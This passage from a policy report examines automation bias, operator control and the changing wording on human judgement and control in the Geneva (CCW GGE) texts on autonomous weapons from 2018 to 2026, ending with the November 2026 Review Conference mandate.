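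The timing of advice also matters. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) found that the timing of AI feedback changed how people under mental load failed, from rapid blind compliance to delayed conflict over what to do. The analysis included only 17 participants, so it justifies testing the timing of a weapon's prompts but not setting a rule.

More reliable machines may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the truck-hunter make two hundred correct matches will probably look less closely at the next one. Making the munition more accurate therefore reduces its errors, but may also make a person less likely to catch those that remain.

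In its May 2025 draft, the UN expert group told states to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" (quoted by Kahn and colleagues). This wording does not specify whether following wrong advice 8% of the time would be acceptable, or how much correct advice people may reject.

### Refusing, stopping and answering for the result

An operator who notices a mistake must be able to act on it. The weapon's default also matters, because a distracted operator delays the strike if the weapon waits for approval but allows it if the weapon attacks unless somebody vetoes the target. The West Point experiment measured whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they failed to act when no advice came, so its encouraging results may not apply to supervised weapons such as the ship's gun, where the danger is that nobody presses stop.

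A person can also have a choice without having control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants heard a signal when a flight became critical and later had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the final flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone saw a bad outcome before answering questions about moral responsibility. A munition's operator would be in a similar position if the warning came too late for any command to reach the munition.

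Military organisations can weaken an operator's power to refuse in less visible ways. If operators have to justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, they will learn to approve. It is much harder to specify how an army should treat operators who refuse than to test whether a stop command works in time.

Training is the usual remedy for these problems. The Canadian lawyer Leah West, whose work Project Ploughshares describes, argues that training must go beyond a basic understanding of the technology. She also expects commanders to hold back a system that might violate IHL, even if this increases the risk to their own forces. Bode and Watts consider stringent training necessary but "not a panacea", since some tasks are too fast or complex for anybody. Testing how trainees perform when the system is wrong would be more informative than a certificate of attendance, which proves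 little, but there is no agreed pass mark.

What the people involved know and can do affects whether anyone can fairly be held accountable. Horowitz and Scharre assign responsibility according to the decisions each person took. This works well when a lawyer approves a building as a target and a pilot bombs it, but badly for air-defence operators whom, in Bode and Watts's words, current arrangements have unintentionally "set up to fail". Punishing such an operator would wrongly suggest that somebody had been in control.

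After Minab, blame could fall on the people who maintained the list of targets, those who approved the school as a target, the commanders who set the pace or the company that built the software. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policy needs a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. Armed forces could use such a taxonomy to assign responsibilities before an attack, and could record what each person saw and decided. They would still have to settle how long to keep the records and who outside the chain of command may read them.

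### "Mindful" control and "meaningful human deliberation"

Holland Michel proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful", which would make the operator's state of mind the test of control. A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, considers the wider context, and notices when tiredness, stress or prejudice is affecting their judgement. Holland Michel objects that an army could satisfy the rules now under discussion with a checklist or "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". According to the same article, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed "meaningful human deliberation", to make human reasoning a non-negotiable part of decisions to use force.

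Both proposals, mindfulness and deliberation, identify what is missing when an operator presses a button on cue, or has a clear picture, a working stop command and plenty of time but is thinking about something else. Mindfulness is mainly a quality of attention. Deliberation is a process of reasoning and would probably be easier to document, because an operator can record the reasons for a decision.

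Holland Michel calls mindfulness a "measurable" standard, but suggests no instrument that could measure it during an attack. Recordings of brain activity are one candidate. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* used them, but excluded three of its twenty recruits for reasons such as poor data and technical faults. Soldiers under fire would be harder to record than volunteers in an experiment. Even a perfect recording might show only that an operator was alert, not whether he or she had considered the school beside the trucks.

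Combat also produces the states of mind that the standard warns against. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls being with a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight that lasted twenty-seven. If exhaustion or stress ruled out mindful control, a commander in that position could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon, even one that others had carefully limited. Some people would welcome that result, but many armies would reject it.

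Holland Michel adds that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act", yet a crew defending a ship from a missile has to rush. States would have to either stop using the ship's gun in automatic mode or accept that the captain acted mindfully when switching it on. If they accepted that, they would again be arguing about how long before a strike a person may make the decision.

Behaviour is easier to measure than attention. Software could record whether an operator opened the latest image, how long it stayed on the screen and how often the operator rejected a suggestion. Trainers could insert false targets into exercises, much as airports test luggage screeners with pictures of weapons. But these measures can mislead. A high approval rate may mean the operator is careless or the machine is accurate, and people can learn to open an image without studying it.

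Two of Holland Michel's practical suggestions would not require directly measuring the user's state of mind. Designers could build an interface that blocks an attack until the user has checked another source for civilians near the target, and officials could verify this feature in a weapon review. After an incident, investigators could also judge the user's conduct against a reasonable standard, asking whether the user paid attention and whether they trusted or dismissed the AI uncritically. Courts already infer states of mind from evidence about what people did and knew.

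These suggestions would improve control over decisions that a person has time to make, but they cannot make up for bad information. A fully attentive analyst who compared two old files on the compound in Minab could still have approved the strike.

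## How the wording changed in the Geneva texts from 2018 to 2026

The GGE's texts contain few of these requirements for the person in control, but the group has rewritten its short description of the human role many times. The table compares the main versions.

| Text | Words for the human role | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary, 2018 | A menu of verbs, adjectives and nouns | None |
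| Guiding principles, 2019 | Human-machine interaction | Should ensure compliance with international law |
| GGE report, 2023 | Control | Needed for compliance |
| Rolling text, July 2024 | Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement | Helps to define the weapons |
| Rolling text, November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | A ban on weapons that operate without it |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Needed for compliance |
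| Final report, September 2026 | Control and human judgement | Required for compliance |

The 2018 list of alternative wordings is the only one of these texts that includes "meaningful". The later texts also list different limits on the weapon, and by 2025 those limits were more informative than the phrase on human control that they accompanied.

### From a menu of terms to "control"

The GGE's 2018 report included a summary in which the chair set out the rival terms side by side. Delegates could combine a verb such as "maintaining", "ensuring" or "exerting" with a qualifier such as "meaningful", "appropriate", "sufficient" or "minimum level of", followed by "human" and a noun such as "control", "judgment", "involvement" or "supervision". This allowed well over a hundred combinations. The summary recorded the disagreement accurately but gave weapon reviewers nothing to apply. A duty to exert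 meaningful human control and a duty to maintain a minimum level of human involvement would permit very different weapons.

In 2019, the CCW's parties avoided the choice by endorsing eleven guiding principles that use the term "human-machine interaction". This interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context, so the idea behind "context-appropriate" was already present. But "interaction" is weaker than most of the other options, because an operator who presses a button when prompted is interacting with the machine.

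The GGE's 2023 report described "control" as needed to uphold compliance with international law, but gave the word no adjective and did not specify that the control must be human. It also called on states to limit, when necessary, the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. States therefore agreed on some parameters of control before they agreed to call it human.

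### The prohibition in the rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The parties left open whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, responded with the rolling text.

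The version of 26 July 2024 used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" to help define the weapons. A system that needed only nominal human input after activation still counted as autonomous, because it operated without such involvement and judgement. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this as a way to prevent bad-faith interpretations. Under that definition, an army could not have exempted a munition from the rules by adding an operator who clicks "approve". Article 36 treated the chair's phrase as equivalent to meaningful human control, and argued that states must not permit any weapon that lacks it. By December 2025 the definition no longer mentioned nominal input.

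The version of 8 November 2024 replaced "involvement" with "control". According to Digital Watch, it treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of the weapons, and prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. This was close to the ban that campaigners wanted. Under this wording, an official would have had an explicit reason to reject a truck-hunting munition if they found that nobody could adequately control it once it was searching.

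By May 2025 the order of "control" and "judgment" had been reversed, and the draft used "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The December 2025 version kept this phrase but dropped the prohibition. Acheson reported that the chair had moved the control clause from the part on how IHL applies to the part containing prohibitions and measures. Several clauses there begin "It is prohibited", but the control clause states only that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that the text did not make clear that a lack of such control "warrants a prohibition".

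A government could reply that the draft implied the ban, because it prohibited the use of weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. If compliance requires control, a weapon that nobody can ever control in the required way cannot be used lawfully, so the prohibition covers it.

This inference is valid, but it would prohibit few weapons. The truck-hunter might be under adequate control in an empty desert, so it is not incapable of lawful use, even if people have little control over it in a town. A manufacturer could also deny the first step by arguing that a very accurate weapon complies with the law without much control. An explicit ban would have prevented the manufacturer's argument, but it might not have prevented the argument about the desert, because the November 2024 wording also depended on context.

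Another clause in the December draft set some of the same limits without mentioning control. It prohibited using a weapon whenever the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent IHL requires in that situation. The clause covered particular uses as well as inherently unlawful designs, so it could have ruled out the munition over the town while permitting it in the desert.

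### The measures listed in December 2025

The December draft lists five measures through which states "should ensure" judgement and control:

1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
2. Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
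3. The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
4. People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
5. States limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

These measures cover most of the limits on target, area, time and number of strikes that Article 36 and the ICRC had recommended, but they set no figures. An army could limit an operation to one province and one month and claim to have restricted its scale, although it would still have to show that it could anticipate and control the effects.

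The verb "should" is also weaker than the "shall" that one GGE chair had used. In a summary reported by Digital Watch, the chair listed as a possible point of consensus that states "shall ensure" that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context. The December list is open-ended because it introduces the measures with "inter alia" (among other things). A state could add to them, but it could also argue that a different measure was enough.

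The fifth measure depends on how states interpret "military objects". The ICRC took the term to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A looser reading would also cover a civilian truck while soldiers were using it.

Elsewhere, under separate headings, the draft says that states should train operators, test the weapons in realistic simulations, provide understandable interfaces and mitigate automation bias. It has no provision on how long a person needs for each decision, how many weapons one person may supervise, or how an army should treat an operator who refuses to attack.

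### The June and July 2026 drafts

The version of 5 June 2026 restored a requirement that Human Rights Watch had noted was missing in December. States would have to be able to adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons operate, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 that compared the June text with the final report. The requirement was still in the draft of the group's final report that the chair circulated on 7 July.

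However, the July draft no longer included the limit to military objects. The ICRC argued that this omission and the lack of a ban on weapons that target people "significantly undermine" the text. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the strike. A weapon restricted to objects that are military by nature would not have the bus in its target profile.

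Even so, the ICRC urged states to keep the draft as a baseline, including the detailed measures on control in paragraph 36. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty made a similar appeal in a statement to the GGE, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Her summary shows that paragraph 36 still contained versions of the first four measures from December, including the limit on the number of engagements.

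Neither organisation insisted on "meaningful" or "context-appropriate". Consistent with its view that the characterisation of control matters more than the term, Human Rights Watch defended the list of measures and asked for only one change to the formula, attaching the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Others still cared about the adjective. On the same day, the peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation held a side event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

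### "Control and human judgement"

The request about "human" responded to a proposal the chair made at the start of the GGE's last session (31 August to 4 September). He suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the original phrase but only "judgement" in the new one, so the control need not be human.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a debate in which several delegations explained their views. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so it is more reliable for their positions than for their exact words. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase was easily read as requiring continuous human control over a weapon in operation, whereas people might exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate.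 The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of a broader set of controls, and that the essential point is to keep human judgement in applying the law.

Britain seems to have had in mind controls such as a software boundary that makes the truck-hunting weapon turn back at the edge of its district. No human operates the boundary during the flight, but a person decided where to put it, so supporters of the old phrase could accept it as human control. According to Hankyoreh 21, which names Portugal and Pakistan among these supporters, they feared that the new phrase could also cover control by a machine without human involvement. For example, an army might use one program to supervise another and call that control.

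In September 2025, Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control. Judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting or stopping an attack or by changing its method or target. If only the judgement has to be human, that ability is lost from the requirement, and an officer who sees that the targeted trucks are full of refugees has met it even if no command can reach the munition.

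Ireland proposed an addition that would have dealt with this case. Other delegates described it as requiring people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. The objection is convincing for the ship's gun in the middle of an engagement, but much less so for a munition that circles for hours. States could have required the capacity only where there is time to use it.

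Delegations that preferred the old phrase looked for a compromise in the rest of the paragraph. The chair's revision apparently stated that humans exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece could accept the new word order for that reason. Canada could accept it if the paragraph still described the human role in deciding how much control was necessary. Bangladesh warned that "indirectly" must not make human involvement remote or merely procedural.

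The ICRC repeated its view that people must control a weapon's effects but not necessarily the weapon itself, and said this followed from existing rules rather than setting a new standard. It considered the measures a minimum, noted that they already set no maximum area or time, and opposed any wording that would make them optional. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them to suit the circumstances.

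The new word order stayed in use. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch presented the final report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference and described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, along with an account of how people exercise them. Türkiye used the same order on the last day of the session. Hankyoreh 21 reported that the United States and others had removed "human control".

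Grammatically, then, "human" no longer modifies both nouns. Human Rights Watch nevertheless summarised the result as affirming that "human control and judgment are required for compliance with international law". A government could defend this reading by citing the account of how control is exercised, but the previous wording was plain enough to make that argument unnecessary.

"Context-appropriate" does not appear in the chair's description or in the summary by Human Rights Watch, but the idea of context remained in the chair's suggestions, in a separate paragraph on the contextual factors that people should consider. Britain and Canada supported this paragraph. A list of factors has an advantage over the adjective because a commander can see what to consider, though it could still leave each state to decide what follows from those factors.

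### What the final report omitted

The GGE adopted its report by consensus at the end of a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September. The official date of adoption is 4 September, and the final text came out on 14 September. By Hankyoreh 21's comparison, the following provisions of the June text are missing from it:

- the ban on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires
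- the commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that no one can use in compliance with IHL
- the limit on the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out autonomously
- the rule against substantially changing targets or mission parameters without human action or approval
- the review of modifications that affect how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets
- the requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

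Human Rights Watch reported that the group also removed the references to ethical considerations and to design and development. The reference to ethics was the only part of the December list that pointed to a purpose beyond legal compliance, so its removal matters to anyone who thinks control should protect dignity.

The adopted text may still contain some provision on mission parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said a few hours before the adoption that it understood paragraph 36(d) not to rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. A rule keeping a weapon within authorised parameters would still restrict it, though less clearly than a rule against changing those parameters without a human.

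The ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects was probably the most serious loss. Israel wanted the clause to require only that people can limit the effects. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the available information, not foresight of everything a weapon will do, and that surprises are common on the battlefield. The United States considered the clause redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without any delegation questioning it, and that it fully reflected existing obligations.

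On both the American and the Austrian argument, the clause added no new law. If that is right, deleting it changes no state's obligations, but it does remove guidance. Under the clause, an official reviewing the truck-hunter could have asked whether its users could anticipate and limit its effects over a town. Under the remaining general rule, the official must first persuade colleagues that IHL requires asking this. The clause also partly made up for the missing ban on weapons without adequate human control, so deleting it made the text depend more on the control formula just as that formula was becoming weaker.

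Delegates disagreed more openly about predictability. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered with definitions already in use in AI and robotics. Traceability, for instance, means recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators can reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements.

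The opponents' concern about the terms was reasonable, because a treaty that used them without definitions would invite disputes. But this was a reason to clarify the provision rather than remove it, since definitions were available during the session and earlier drafts had asked only for "adequate" predictability. Two months later, a research paper for the German parliament, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), still listed predictability among the criteria for meaningful or effective human control, along with information and understanding, monitoring, effective means of intervention, and responsibility.

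The ICRC says that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those who asked to restore the deleted limit on engagements, because it gave useful, concrete guidance about the scale of an operation. Without it, a weapon that could strike twenty times might operate in the same area and for the same period as a weapon that could strike once.

States also disagreed about which body of law control is meant to uphold. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL", which gave human rights lawyers some room to argue for stricter control. Human Rights Watch reported that the final report covers only IHL. In den Bosch described its scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to wording that the United States had proposed and Britain and Canada had supported. That phrase could be wider than IHL because human rights law also applies in armed conflict,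 as Panama and Bangladesh had pointed out. States that wanted the narrow scope will probably reject this interpretation.

While the group was weakening the requirements, it may have widened the range of weapons they cover. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the definitions. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technological components to be "functionally integrated", while the final version requires them only to be "operating together". The final version also includes any combination "capable of" carrying out the critical functions with fatal results. In Sari's view, this could bring in individual sensors and computers in a network merely because they can contribute to targeting. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

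A broad definition makes it harder for an army to avoid the rules by splitting a weapon across several devices. It also gives governments a reason to keep the rules loose, since those rules may apply to much of their military network.

### How states interpreted the result

Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and said the outcome fell well below its expectations. It still considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a protocol, and argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch said Russia and the United States had weakened widely supported provisions, but it also considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. It counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. These supporters could hope to restore the missing measures once negotiations began.

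Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but insisted that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. The United States also opposed a new binding instrument because it considered existing law enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint.

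Türkiye gave the most detailed account of how little it thought the text changed. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no legal obligations, and that provisions containing "must" only restate duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not accept that agreeing to a paragraph on weapon reviews bound it to conduct the reviews the Protocol requires. It also denied that its agreement showed that the provisions were customary law.

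This reading is hard to refute from the control formula alone, because the formula presents control as a means of complying with existing law. The ICRC, which wants a new treaty, had also said that the duty to control a weapon's effects comes from existing rules. Türkiye and the ICRC disagree about how much those rules require. Türkiye denied that they require constant direct control, which the ICRC does not claim either. But the ICRC believes that they require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of each attack, and states deleted the clause that expressed this most clearly.

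### The mandate of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudging the nature of any instrument, and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

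Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Researchers for the German parliament had judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition. The conference ended without a treaty mandate, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to the same two countries.

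After an all-night session, the conference adopted a weaker mandate on 21 November. It asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. The AFP news agency described the decision more hopefully, as opening a path towards an international agreement (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

Both descriptions are fair. The 2023 mandate covered only "elements of an instrument", whereas the new one covers an instrument, so the GGE has a more definite product to work towards. But the new mandate does not oblige anyone to negotiate a treaty. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the drafting will continue until 2028 and that the conference left the question of legal force to a recommendation by the GGE. Since the group works by consensus, Russia or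 the United States could block a recommendation for binding rules, and any state could block putting "human" back before "control".
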